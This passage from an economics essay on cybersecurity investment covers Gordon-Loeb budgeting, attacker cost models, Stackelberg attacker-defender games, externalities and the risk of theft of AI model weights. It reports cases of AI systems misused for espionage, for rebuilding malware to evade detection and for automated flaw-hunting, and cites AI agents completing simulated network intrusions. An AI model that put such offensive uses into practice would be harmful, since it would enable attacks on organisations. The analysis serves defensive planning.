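(gain / cost) × (1 − effectiveness),

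where effectiveness is the share of attacks that the product stops. Since 1 − effectiveness is the attacker's chance of success, the index is pG/C again, as the defender estimates it.

In their example, amateur intruders cost a firm $1,000 a year. The firm can harden its operating systems, which means removing weak points from them, or it can install software that detects intrusions. Cremonini and Martini assume that a successful attack gains ten times what it costs:

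| | Hardening | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks stopped | 75% | 33% |
| Price | $300 | $100 |
| Loss prevented | $750 | $333 |
| Defender's return | 1.5 | 2.33 |
| Defender's net saving | $450 | $233 |
| Return-on-attack | 2.5 | 6.7 |

(The paper's text swaps the two prices, but its arithmetic uses the ones shown here. It also cuts 6.7 to 6.6. The row for net saving is an addition.)

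Detection gives the defender a higher return, but hardening does better on return-on-attack because it leaves the attacker with much less. Cremonini and Martini conclude that the defender's return, the usual index, does not distinguish between limiting the damage from attacks and discouraging attackers.

The example doesn't quite show that. The defender's net saving, which Gordon and Loeb maximise, is already higher for hardening, at $450 against $233. The defender's return gives the wrong answer here because it is a ratio, which can rank a small saving from a cheap measure above a larger saving.

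The index is more useful as a test of deterrence. An attack pays whenever the index is above 1, so neither product would deter an attacker with ample resources. When the gain is ten times the cost, the defender has to stop more than 90% of attacks to deter the attacker.

A second example makes a better case for the index. A firm has a firewall that stops 90% of attacks, but staff find it a nuisance, so managers loosen its rules. This halves both its effectiveness and its running cost. The defender's return stays the same, but the attacker's return rises to five and a half times its former level. If the firm had also hardened its systems behind the firewall, the attacker's return would have ended up only slightly higher than with the strict firewall alone. Yet an accountant would have cut the hardening while the firewall worked well, because it then prevented only $75 of losses a year for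 its $300.

### Why most possible attacks never happen

In 2011 about two billion people used the internet, and most of them ignored most security advice. In one survey, 20% of respondents had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in a given year below 5%. Florêncio and Herley explained the low rate of hijacking by the attacker's finances. A criminal who attacks people in bulk makes a profit only if the successful attacks bring in more than the whole campaign costs, including the attempts that fail.

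They considered a customer with $100 in the bank who uses her dog's name as her password. Suppose 1% of customers do this, and a program can find the dog's name for 1% of them and the bank username for 1% of those. The attack then opens one account in a million. If it is that easy, other criminals will try it too, and they will all get into the same accounts. If 100 criminals share the proceeds, each earns an average of $1 per million customers attacked. The careless customer is safe because most other people are careless in different ways. *Small World*, another of Herley's papers, shows more generally that attackers who collide in this way always extract less together than one would alone.

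An attacker can avoid this waste by identifying good targets in advance, but that is hard when they are rare. Herley considers a criminal who needs one attack in 20 to succeed when only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking. The criminal must find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley concludes that attacks requiring effort for each victim are profitable only if value is visible and concentrated in a few places.

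This is a plausible account of why careless people mostly escape harm, although Florêncio and Herley built it to fit that fact and did not test it on new data. It gives a frontier AI developer no reason to feel safe, because the developer's value is about as visible and concentrated as it could be. Florêncio and Herley acknowledge that their model leaves out attackers who want one particular victim, or who value an asset at more than its sale price. Such an attacker looks for the victim's weakest point, and other people's carelessness no longer helps. Herley notes that if the prize were unlimited, the profit condition would rule out no attack. He thought this never happened in financial crime, but a state may value G much more highly than any criminal would.

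### Attackers who put off work

Better evidence comes from records of actual attacks. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) studied about two million attack signatures, the traces by which Symantec's security software recognised attacks on its customers' computers. The records, collected in July 2013, cover more than a million machines over periods of up to three years.

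In their model, an attacker pays the cost of building an exploit once, before earning anything. Maintaining an existing exploit costs very little by comparison, and its income declines slowly as people update their machines. A new exploit is therefore worth building only for the additional machines it can reach. Suppose each infected machine earns an attacker $1 and a new exploit costs $50,000. The new exploit may well pay if it reaches 80,000 machines that the old one could not. If it uses a second flaw in the same version of the same program, it reaches the same machines as before and earns nothing extra.

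Allodi and colleagues therefore predicted that criminals who attack in bulk would use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new exploits. The records broadly support these predictions. When a machine was attacked twice, the second attack usually exploited the same flaw as the first. Even when the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% of pairs used the same exploit.

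There was one clear exception to the pattern of one exploit per version. Attackers used two different flaws in version 7 of the browser Internet Explorer. When the researchers compared published code for the two exploits, they found that one was essentially a rearrangement of the other, with different variable names. The second exploit had cost almost nothing to make, so the exception fits the theory. (For server software, the results were too close to call.)

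There may be other explanations for the delay, such as that the few people with the skill to write exploits are busy. Allodi and colleagues doubt this because competing sellers trade exploits on underground markets, but they could not observe the writers directly. The data are also old and cover mass attacks, whereas a targeted attacker may build a new exploit for a single victim. The delay also depends on exploits being expensive to build. As that cost approaches zero, the attacker in the model can use any flaw at any time, so AI tools that write exploits cheaply would weaken the pattern.

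### A return of 1,425%

If attackers are so constrained by costs, it is odd to read that they earn enormous returns. The best-known figure comes from Trustwave (2015), a security company, whose *Global Security Report* put the return on a ransomware campaign at 1,425%. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them.)

The campaign was hypothetical. Trustwave took prices from advertisements on underground markets in 2014 and added up one month's costs:

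| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Ransomware program | $3,000 |
| Rental of an "exploit kit" that infects visitors to a web page | $500 |
| Access to hacked websites that send 20,000 visitors a day | $1,800 |
| Daily disguise to get past antivirus software | $600 |
| **Total** | **$5,900** |

To estimate the income, Trustwave assumed that the kit infects the computers of 10% of visitors and that 0.5% of those victims pay a $300 ransom. That makes ten payments a day, or $90,000 in a month. Subtracting the costs leaves a profit of $84,100, which is 14.25 times the amount spent.

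The costs and the infection rate came from real advertisements, but the infection rate was quoted by the person selling the kit. Trustwave chose the payment rate from reports that ranged from 0.3% to 30%. If the kit infected 1% of visitors and 0.3% of those infected paid, the criminal would take in $5,400, which is less than the costs. The calculation also requires 600,000 different visitors in a month, since the same person can't become a new victim every day.

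The costs leave out the criminal's own time, the expense of laundering the ransoms and the risk of prison. If the month's work is worth $10,000 and launderers keep half the income, the return falls to 183%, even with Trustwave's other assumptions intact. A return this high is also doubtful if anyone with $5,900 can earn it, because more criminals would compete for the same victims and the people selling the tools would raise their prices.

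Trustwave called 0.5% a conservative assumption and set out all its arithmetic in the report, but its press release and American Banker left out the qualifications. The press release said that attackers "receive" an estimated 1,425% return. American Banker's *Hackers' Schemes Prove Extremely Profitable* said that criminals were getting this return "on average" and reported the $90,000 of income as profit, although no one had measured what any criminal earned.

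Even a correct profit percentage would be a poor guide to who is in danger. The imaginary campaign makes a profit of $84,100. Attacking the large firm in the earlier table yields a profit of only 100%, but that comes to $1 million.

### What an exploit's price leaves out

Exploit prices are the closest thing to a public measure of C, but they are hard to observe. Allodi (2018) had to infiltrate a Russian cybercrime market to study what drives criminals to adopt new attacks. Prices vary widely. The exploit kit Trustwave described rented for $500 a month in 2014, while Nevo and colleagues' example of a way in through Chrome cost $500,000.

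Part of that gap comes from differences in what the buyer gets. A kit's owner rents the same exploits to many criminals and spreads the development cost among them. These exploits work mainly on people who have not updated their software. An attacker who needs a flaw that nobody has fixed, in a program the target keeps up to date, has to pay much more.

The price of an exploit also depends on what buyers hope to gain from it. In Schechter and Smith's model, E is the most that a thief would pay for an exploit, and it rises with the value of what the thief can steal. A high price may therefore mean that the software is hard to break, which is good news for a defender, but it may instead mean that its users are worth robbing.

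An exploit is only one part of an operation. An attacker who takes over an employee's browser still has to reach the systems that hold the model's weights, copy terabytes of data without anyone noticing, and have staff who can do all this.

For an attacker who already owns an exploit, its price overstates the cost of using it, as Nevo and colleagues warned. Each use only risks exposing the exploit, which the attacker would then have to replace. If a replacement costs $500,000 and each use carries a 5% chance of exposure, the expected cost is $25,000 per operation. If the target's monitoring is good enough to expose the exploit half the time, the expected cost rises to $250,000. That might deter a criminal gang, but it is a small part of the $10 million that RAND allows for a state's standard operation.

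## Models in which attacker and defender respond to each other

Gordon and Loeb model a firm that takes the threat as given, and Schechter and Smith model a thief who takes the defences as given. In practice each side can react to the other. So a manager can't estimate the threat probability and then set a budget to match, because the budget affects that probability.

Economists often treat the contest between attacker and defender as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before responding. The defender usually moves first, since a company has to build its defences before anyone can probe them. Economists solve the game by working backwards. They find the attacker's best reply to each possible security budget, then pick the budget that costs the defender least given that reply.

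### A game with four budgets

The retailer and the thief serve as a small example, with the same figures as before: a 50% chance that a thief takes an interest, a $10 million loss from a breach, a $1 million prize for the thief and a cost of $150,000 per attempt.

| Retailer spends | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Thief's net gain from attacking | Thief's reply | Retailer's spending plus expected loss |
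|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $250,000 | Attack | $2.0 million |
| $0.5 million | 20% | $50,000 | Attack | $1.5 million |
| $1.0 million | 12% | −$30,000 | Stay away | $1.0 million |
| $1.5 million | 8% | −$70,000 | Stay away | $1.5 million |

The best budget is again $1 million, but only if the thief sees the retailer's security before deciding whether to attack. If the thief can't see it, a retailer that expected no attack would spend nothing, and a thief who guessed this would attack. A retailer that expected an attack would spend $500,000, which would still leave the attack profitable. The only outcome in which neither side would want to change its choice is therefore a $500,000 budget and an attack. This costs the retailer $1.5 million, which is $500,000 more than if it could visibly commit to the larger budget first.

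### An attacker who can try again

The thief in this game makes at most one attempt. In *Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity and their Optimal Investment Decisions*, Ebel and Mitra (2023) let the attacker choose how many attempts to make, and combined this with Gordon and Loeb's model of the defender. They adapted the attacker's side from a problem about nuclear-age weapons that RAND researchers posed around 1951.

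Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of y attempts succeeds is

T = 1 − (1 − s)^y,

and the attacker chooses y to make GT − cy as large as possible. No attempt is worth making if s is at or below 1 − e^(−c/G). When c is small compared with G, this is almost exactly c/G, the deterrence threshold for a single attempt. Above the threshold, the attacker keeps trying until one more attempt would add less than it costs, and the chance of a breach is

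T* = 1 − c / (−G ln(1 − s)).

With a prize of $100,000 and a cost of $10,000 per attempt, these formulas give:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds (s) | Attempts | Attacker spends | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 | $17,000 | 94% |
| 50% | 2.8 | $28,000 | 86% |
| 24% | 3.7 | $37,000 | 64% |
| 15% | 3.0 | $30,000 | 38% |
| 9.5% | 0 | $0 | 0% |

(A fraction of an attempt represents a less thorough one.) The attacker works hardest against middling defences, because a weak system usually falls at the first or second try and most attempts on a strong one fail. The attacker never spends more than 1/e of the prize's value, which mirrors Gordon and Loeb's result for the defender.

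The defender knows how the attacker will react and chooses z to minimise

L · T*(S(z, v)) + z.

Here L is the cost of a breach. Ebel and Mitra do not multiply it by a threat probability, because the game determines whether anyone attacks.

### All in, some or none

Ebel and Mitra proved that for a broad class of log-convex breach functions, the defender's best level of spending is always "all in", "some" or "none". Going "all in" means paying the "price of deterrence", the smallest budget that makes the attacker give up. Spending "some" means accepting that attacks will continue.

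In one of their examples a breach costs the defender $100,000, the attacker's figures are those in the table above, and the breach function is Gordon and Loeb's second, with α = 0.0001. The next table compares the best budgets with those from the one-sided model, which assumes exactly one attempt:

| Vulnerability (v) | One-sided budget | Two-sided budget | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $7,300 | $4,600 | All in |
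| 0.50 | $17,900 | $23,900 | All in |
| 0.70 | $25,700 | $55,900 | All in |
| 0.79 | $26,400 | $89,800 | All in |
| 0.85 | $19,900 | $0 | None |

At a vulnerability of 0.79, the defender should spend about 90% of the cost of a breach, more than three times the optimal amount in the one-sided model. Ebel and Mitra conclude that the one-sided model leads to too little spending over broad ranges of vulnerability. In the top row it leads to too much, because a fairly safe system needs only a little more protection to deter the attacker and the one-sided model includes spending beyond that point.

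The budget then falls from over $90,000 to nothing. In an earlier version of the work, *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) put the drop at a vulnerability of about 0.80. Beyond that point, deterrence costs more than the expected loss, and a budget too small to deter the attacker would provoke them into trying harder.

Half measures are the worst choice here. Suppose a defender with a vulnerability of 0.79 spends $50,000. The attacker doubles the number of attempts, and the chance of a breach falls only from 94% to 64%. The defender's total cost is about $114,000, compared with $94,000 for doing nothing and $90,000 for deterrence. (The breach never becomes more likely as spending rises, but the total bill does go up.)

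Another of their examples uses the first breach function, with β = 1.1, a prize of $70,000 and a cost of $3,500 per attempt. At a vulnerability of 0.64, the defender should spend about $94,000 on deterrence, six times the one-sided budget. From about 0.65 to 0.92, it should spend nothing. Above 0.92 it should spend "some", but the formulas give only a few hundred dollars, so in practice the defender either pays for deterrence or spends almost nothing.

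These sudden jumps make the model hard to use. Managers who estimate vulnerability at 0.78 and at 0.82 would reach opposite decisions, and nobody can measure vulnerability that precisely. The model also assumes that the attacker knows s, and that a failed attempt neither teaches the attacker anything nor alerts the defender. A broader and more reliable conclusion is that modest improvements help much less than the one-sided model implies if an attacker can keep trying.

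### Finding flaws first and fixing them faster

Ebel and Mitra treat security as a single good that the defender buys. Majumdar and Chavan (October 2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, split it into finding flaws before an attacker does and repairing the damage after a break-in. They were thinking of attacks on AI systems, including prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

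Suppose a system has a fixed number N of flaws, each round of testing has a chance of at least ε of finding each remaining flaw, and repairs are permanent. The defender then fixes all the flaws in an average of at most N/ε rounds. If the system keeps growing, there can be open flaws at every moment even if the defender eventually fixes each one.

In their game, the attacker and defender race to find a flaw. The defender finds flaws at a rate m. An attacker who puts in effort a finds them at a rate ra, where r is the attacker's productivity, so the attacker wins with probability ra/(ra + m). If the attacker wins, the defender repairs the break-in at a rate μ, so the attacker has access for an average time of 1/μ. Access is worth g to the attacker per unit of time, and each unit of effort costs c.

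The first sliver of effort gives the attacker a chance of winning of r/m per unit, and a win is worth g/μ. Searching is therefore pointless when gr/(mμ) is no more than c, or

mμ ≥ gr/c.

The defender can reach this threshold through better discovery, faster repair or both. Faster repair deters attackers because it makes a successful break-in less valuable.

Majumdar and Chavan solved the game for 25,921 combinations of the prices of discovery and repair. The solutions fell into five regimes, depending on the prices: the defender buys nothing extra, buys only discovery, buys only repair, buys both but is still attacked, or deters attacks entirely. With their figures, deterrence is best if a unit of discovery costs no more than 1 or a unit of repair no more than 0.25. Buying nothing extra is best if discovery costs at least 2 and repair at least 6.

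Between these regions, a defender can rationally choose to leave the attacker undeterred. When discovery costs 1.5 and repair costs 2, the options compare as follows:

| | Extra spending | Chance of a break-in | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 | 50% | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Some discovery, more repair | 1.40 | 33% | 1.63 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 3.43 | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

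The last step to deterrence costs about 2.03 and saves 1.63, so the defender should not take it. This is the retailer's stopping rule with the attacker's reaction included. The five regimes follow from the model's structure, but Majumdar and Chavan chose the numbers for illustration and did not fit them to real attacks.

The model assumes that harm builds up only while the attacker has access, and that repair ends the harm. This fits an intruder who is reading a company's email better than it fits the theft of weights. Fixing the flaw does not get back weights that a thief has already copied, so fast repair helps only if it interrupts the transfer.

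### When defence makes attackers invest

Defences may also work less well once attackers have studied them. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, May 2026) models an attacker whose spending on AI strengthens attacks on any system and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for instance by helping the attacker evade a detector.

In a simplified form, the chance of a breach is

q₀h / [q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δd)],

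where q₀ is the chance before either side uses AI, h is the strength of the attack (1 without AI), d is the amount of defensive AI, and δ is how well each unit of it works. The attacker's AI raises h and lowers δ. Suppose q₀ is 50%, and AI doubles h from 1 to 2 and halves δ from 1 to 0.5:

| Defensive AI (d) | Breach chance, attacker without AI | Breach chance, attacker with AI | Gain from the attacker's AI |
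|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 4 | 17% | 40% | 23 points |
| 20 | 5% | 15% | 11 points |

Suppose the prize is $1 million and AI costs the attacker $200,000. AI is then worth buying only if it raises the chance of a breach by more than 20 percentage points, which it does only against the defender in the middle row. That defender's own investment in AI gives the attacker a reason to invest too. The defender's investment still reduces the chance of a breach, but from 50% to 40% rather than to the 17% the defender might have expected. If the attacker's AI did not change δ, it would raise the chance of a breach in the middle row by only 12 points, and the attacker would not buy it.

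Bono thinks defenders no longer provoke attackers into adopting AI, because it now costs so little to adopt that attackers use it whatever the defender does. Attackers still choose how much to invest, and in the model more defence can, up to a point, raise the return on attacking. Bono proved that each side's investment settles at a single steady level if defences do not erode too quickly.

The model also covers companies with many systems to watch. If a fixed security team divides its attention among 100 systems and learns nothing about one from an attack on another, the attacker's relative advantage is 100 times as large as with one system. If the team can use every warning on every system, the advantage does not grow. Even if a warning is only 10% as useful on other systems as on its own, the advantage grows only about ninefold. This is an argument for connecting a company's existing alarms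 before buying more. However, Bono did not estimate h or δ from data, so a company cannot use the model to predict how quickly its own defences will wear out.

### How AI is changing the cost of an attack

In all three models, the defender does worse as the cost of attacking falls. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's experiments, a defender needs no extra spending when a unit of the attacker's effort costs 4 or more. At 0.6, spending on deterrence is still worthwhile. At 0.125, the defender's best option is to spend only on repair and accept a break-in about 73% of the time.

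The cost of deterrence depends on the breach function. In Ebel and Mitra's first example, the defender has a vulnerability of 0.5. If the attacker's cost per attempt falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the cost of deterrence rises from $24,000 to $57,000 under Gordon and Loeb's second function. Under their first function, with β = 1, it rises from $43,000 to $493,000, nearly five times the cost of a breach.

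Attack costs are probably falling. Murphy and Stone (2025) argued in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a shortage of skilled labour, rather than of vulnerable targets, had limited the number of attacks. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Firms without such a policy may have escaped because attacking them wasn't worth an expert's time.

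Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case. The company, the American developer of the Claude models, concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. AI did 80–90% of the work, and people intervened at perhaps four to six decision points per campaign.

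This affects c most directly. If labour were the only cost and AI were free, c would fall to between a tenth and a fifth of its former level. The real saving was probably smaller, because the group also had to build the system that directed the AI and catch Claude's mistakes, such as invented login details.

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) noted that nobody had reported a general-purpose AI system carrying out a real attack from start to finish, and that AI systems lost track during long sequences of steps. They have since improved. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. In Ebel and Mitra's terms, this is evidence about s, and it is more worrying because repeating an attempt costs little. If each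 attempt has an independent 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 94%.

Some attempts are already very cheap. *Mako* (2026) describes an AI system that broke into practice websites for about $4.61 each. This is a poor estimate of the cost of attacking a well-defended company, because the websites were test targets and the figure excludes the cost of developing the system.

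In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account for how worrying its use of AI was, and the share at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and the score does not measure whether attacks succeeded.

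Their data are more useful for showing which costs AI reduces. About 69% of the accounts used AI to develop tools, mostly malicious software, while only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. During that year, therefore, AI mainly made preparation cheaper. Ebel and Mitra's model does not include the fixed costs of preparation, but they matter in the work of Allodi and colleagues, where the expense of building a new exploit makes criminals slow to adopt one.

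A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Three of its findings correspond to different parameters:

- A group whose methods matched Russian state espionage used AI to check whether security products had detected its tools and to rebuild any that they had. This is the erosion in Bono's model, a fall in δ. Anthropic wrote that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", though it added that attackers can outpace new detections "at least in theory".
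- A group of Chinese-speaking operators, at least two of them undergraduates, ran AI systems that searched for unknown flaws around the clock. One of these produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. This raises r, the attacker's productivity in Majumdar and Chavan's race.
- Several groups ran their attacks on AI accounts stolen from other organisations, so their victims paid for the computing. This lowers c further.

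Anthropic says these cases are not typical. It chose them because they were notable, it can see only the misuse of its own AI models, and it has a commercial interest in how people view AI security. But the cases are specific enough to show that the mechanisms in the attacker-defender models exist, though not how common they are.

AI may also weaken Herley's argument that attacks requiring effort for each victim are rarely profitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents can read through a victim's files, work out what is valuable and tailor the attack, at little extra cost per victim. This matters most to ordinary firms, because a frontier AI developer was always worth individual attention. For such a developer, the greater change may be that more groups can afford a tailored attack.

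### Cheaper defence, and the wait for repairs

Defenders can use the same tools. In a two-week trial, AISI used several frontier models to look for mistakes in the configuration of its own research platform. The models made problems easier to find, and AISI's staff found and fixed several real ones.

In theory this could cancel out the attacker's gains. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, when AI makes the attacker's search ten times as productive, deterrence remains worth buying if discovery also becomes ten times cheaper. In 2019 Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe suggested an outcome still more favourable to the defender. As Murphy and Stone summarise their argument, extra investment by both sides helps the attacker at first, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. At high levels of investment it helps the defender, who may eventually find every flaw in a fixed system.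 However, real systems keep changing, and many firms invest too little to reach that point.

In 23 controlled contests reported in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), AI defenders patched 54.3% of flaws, while AI attackers gained initial access 28.3% of the time. But when defenders had to keep their systems running and prevent every intrusion, their advantage was no longer statistically significant. A company guarding model weights has to meet something like this stricter standard, because a thief needs to copy them only once.

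Repair may be harder to make cheaper. AI can produce a plausible but false report of a flaw in seconds, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that experts may need hours or days to review it. Even a correct fix can break something else, so companies test fixes before installing them.

Because of these delays, a defender can fall behind even when both sides' AI improves equally. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models flaws as a queue for a limited repair team, where the number of attackers exploiting each open flaw can multiply. In a numerical example, scaling up both sides' AI by the same factor sometimes left the system less safe. If a defender uses AI to find flaws faster than its staff can fix them, the main effect is a longer queue.

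## Losses that fall on others

The defenders in these models set their security budgets by counting only their own losses, but a breach often costs other people money too. Economists call this cost to others an externality. British banks, for example, left their customers to bear losses from cash-machine fraud.

In 2014 hackers used a supplier's login to enter the payment systems of Home Depot, an American chain of hardware shops, and exposed about 56 million payment cards. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the US president's economists, puts the company's own losses at roughly $300 million. The card issuers faced a bill of about $440 million for refunding fraud and replacing cards, so outsiders lost around one and a half times as much as Home Depot. (The two figures may overlap, because Home Depot later settled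 with some of the issuers.)

The imbalance can be much greater. In 2016 criminals took over internet-connected devices that still had their factory passwords, and used the devices to flood Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic, with requests. People had trouble reaching Twitter, Netflix and other sites for much of a day. The devices' owners lost very little, and the manufacturers had saved money by leaving security out.

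Even a firm that weighs its own costs and benefits correctly will spend too little on security. The Council of Economic Advisers calls this rational underinvestment.

### How far a firm underspends

Gordon and Loeb, with Lucyshyn and Zhou, added outside losses to their model in 2015, in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*. L now stands for the firm's private potential loss. Outsiders lose γ dollars for every dollar the firm loses, so the potential loss to everyone is (1 + γ)L. The net benefit of spending z, counting everyone, is

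[v − S(z, v)](1 + γ)L − z,

and the best budget satisfies

−S_z(z, v) · (1 + γ)L = 1.

The firm stops spending earlier, where −S_z · L = 1. Its last dollar saves the firm one dollar but saves everyone together 1 + γ dollars, so further spending would still be worthwhile for society as a whole.

The proof of the 1/e rule works as before with (1 + γ)L in place of L. If the breach function is log-convex, the best budget for everyone is therefore at most

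(1 + γ)vL / e.

Once γ passes e − 1, or about 1.72, this ceiling is higher than vL, the firm's entire expected loss.

The table uses the firm from the earlier worked example, with a vulnerability of 0.64, a private potential loss of $400,000 and Gordon and Loeb's first breach function. The $126,274 figure comes from the 2015 paper. The rows for γ = 10 and γ = 100 are additions calculated with the same formula.

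| Outside loss per dollar of private loss (γ) | Expected loss to everyone before spending | Best budget for everyone | Ceiling | Chance that an attack then succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $256,000 | $60,000 | $94,000 | 40% |
| 1 | $512,000 | $126,274 | $188,000 | 28% |
| 10 | $2.8 million | $431,000 | $1.04 million | 12% |
| 100 | $25.9 million | $1.51 million | $9.5 million | 4% |

When losses to outsiders equal the firm's own, counting both slightly more than doubles the best security budget. The extra $66,274 saves the firm about $47,000 and saves outsiders the same amount. The firm and outsiders gain overall, but the firm itself ends up about $19,000 worse off, so it will not spend the money voluntarily.

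At γ = 100, the best budget is nearly six times the firm's own expected loss of $256,000. Spending that budget would leave the firm about $1.3 million worse off and save outsiders about $14.4 million.

The size of the shortfall depends on the breach function. Under Gordon and Loeb's second function, the same firm would spend about $30,000 if it counted only its own losses. The budget that is best for everyone is $185,000 at γ = 1, about six times as much, but it rises only to $1.06 million at γ = 100.

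Counting outsiders' losses can also raise the recommended budget above zero. Under the first function, a firm with a vulnerability of 0.10 has no reason of its own to buy extra security, but it should spend about $9,500 if outsiders would lose twice as much as the firm.

### When defence sends the attacker next door

In the examples so far, one firm's security has only helped others, but it can also harm them. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) describes a burglar who picks one of several identical houses at random. An owner can put up a visible alarm, which makes the burglar choose another house.

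Suppose a burglar will rob one of ten houses at random and the burglary will cost its owner $20,000, so each owner's expected loss is $2,000. One owner installs an alarm and removes that risk. The burglar now picks from nine houses, and each neighbour's chance of a burglary rises from 10% to 11.1%. The neighbours' expected losses rise by $2,000 in total, the same amount the first owner saved.

This can lead to overspending. If an alarm costs $3,000, nobody wants to be the first to buy one. But if an insurer makes five of the owners install alarms, each of the other five faces an expected loss of $4,000 and buys one too. The street has then spent $30,000 to prevent a $20,000 burglary, and the burglar may rob the next street instead.

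Hidden protection has the opposite effect. Thieves cannot tell which cars contain LoJack, a device that helps police find stolen cars, so every car becomes riskier to steal. Kunreuther and Heal cite a study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt in which the owners who paid for LoJack received less than 10% of its total benefit, and the rest went to other people.

Computer attacks can follow either pattern. Shim (2010), in *Interdependent Risk and Cyber Security*, argued that firms underinvest against viruses and other untargeted attacks, because each clean computer protects the rest, and overinvest against targeted attacks, because a strong defence diverts the attacker to other firms. In Korean survey data, however, firms that had suffered targeted attacks invested less than firms that had suffered untargeted ones. Shim counted this as partial support for the theory, but it does not fit the theory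 well, since overinvestment should lead to high spending. Nor can anyone tell from a survey of budgets what level of spending would have been best for everyone.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

Several organisations often protect something together, and what each should do depends on how their efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three cases, using the example of a walled city. In the total effort case, the strength of the wall depends on the sum of all the builders' work. In the weakest link case, it depends on the lowest stretch, because attackers can climb over there. In the best shot case, the city has several walls and its defence depends only on the highest.

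In an invented example, two firms share a computer system worth $10 million to firm A and $2 million to firm B. Each unit of effort costs $1 million. If x units of effort count, the system keeps working with probability 1 − e^(−x).

| | Effort that counts | A's own choice | B's own choice | Chance that the system works | Chance at the best joint effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum | 2.3 units | 0 | 90% | 92% |
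| Weakest link | The lower of the two | 0.7 units | 0.7 units | 50% | 83% |
| Best shot | The higher of the two | 2.3 units | 0 | 90% | 92% |

Under total effort and best shot, the firm with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work and the other free-rides. Reliability is slightly too low because A ignores B's $2 million. Under weakest link, the firm with the least to gain sets the level for both. A would do more, but any effort above B's 0.7 units is wasted. The resulting 50% reliability is the best outcome the two firms can sustain on their own. They could also settle at any lower level, including zero, because each would match the other there.

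Varian also showed that when firms have different costs, adding firms makes a total-effort system more reliable. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include a firm for which effort is very expensive. If all the firms are identical, a weakest-link system can reach the best joint outcome no matter how many there are. Weak links therefore cause underspending mainly when some firms care less or face higher costs than others, or when people outside the group also stand to lose.

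### Why one firm's neglect can spread

Even identical firms can get stuck at a bad outcome. Kunreuther and Heal's main example is an airline that screens its own passengers' luggage but accepts bags from other airlines. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988 started in Malta and was moved to another plane at Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it there or at Heathrow.

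Suppose that an airline without screening has a 20% chance of losing $1,000 to a bomb among its own bags. It also has a 10% chance of passing a bomb to the other airline, which would lose the same amount. Screening costs $185 and catches every bomb that an airline's own passengers check in. The expected costs are:

| | Airline 2 screens | Airline 2 does not screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Airline 1 screens** | $185 each | Airline 1 pays $285, Airline 2 pays $200 |
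| **Airline 1 does not screen** | Airline 1 pays $200, Airline 2 pays $285 | $280 each |

If both airlines screen, neither wants to stop, because stopping would raise its cost from $185 to $200. If neither screens, neither wants to start, because starting alone would raise its cost from $280 to $285. Each would save $95 if they started together.

Screening is worth less to an airline with a careless partner because a plane can be destroyed only once. If a bomb that its partner missed destroys the plane, the airline has gained nothing by stopping other bombs itself.

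The problem is worse on a computer network, where one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and losses, a firm with one unprotected neighbour would pay up to $180 to protect itself. With nine unprotected neighbours it would pay about $77, and with 49 about $1.

### Several developers with similar models

Suppose three AI developers hold models of similar ability. An attack succeeds 5% of the time against either of the two careful developers and 40% of the time against the careless one. A thief who knows these odds and can make only one attempt attacks the careless developer. If the careful developers reduced their own risk to 1%, the thief's chance of getting a model would still be 40%.

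A thief with time to attack all three developers has about a 46% chance of stealing at least one model, if the attempts are independent. Better security at the two careful developers would lower this only to 41%, while bringing the careless developer up to their present level would lower it to 14%.

Both calculations assume that a thief would accept any of the three models. If one model is clearly better than the others, a thief may target it despite its stronger defences, and its developer's security then matters most. The public benefit of each developer's security therefore depends partly on how close the developers are in ability.

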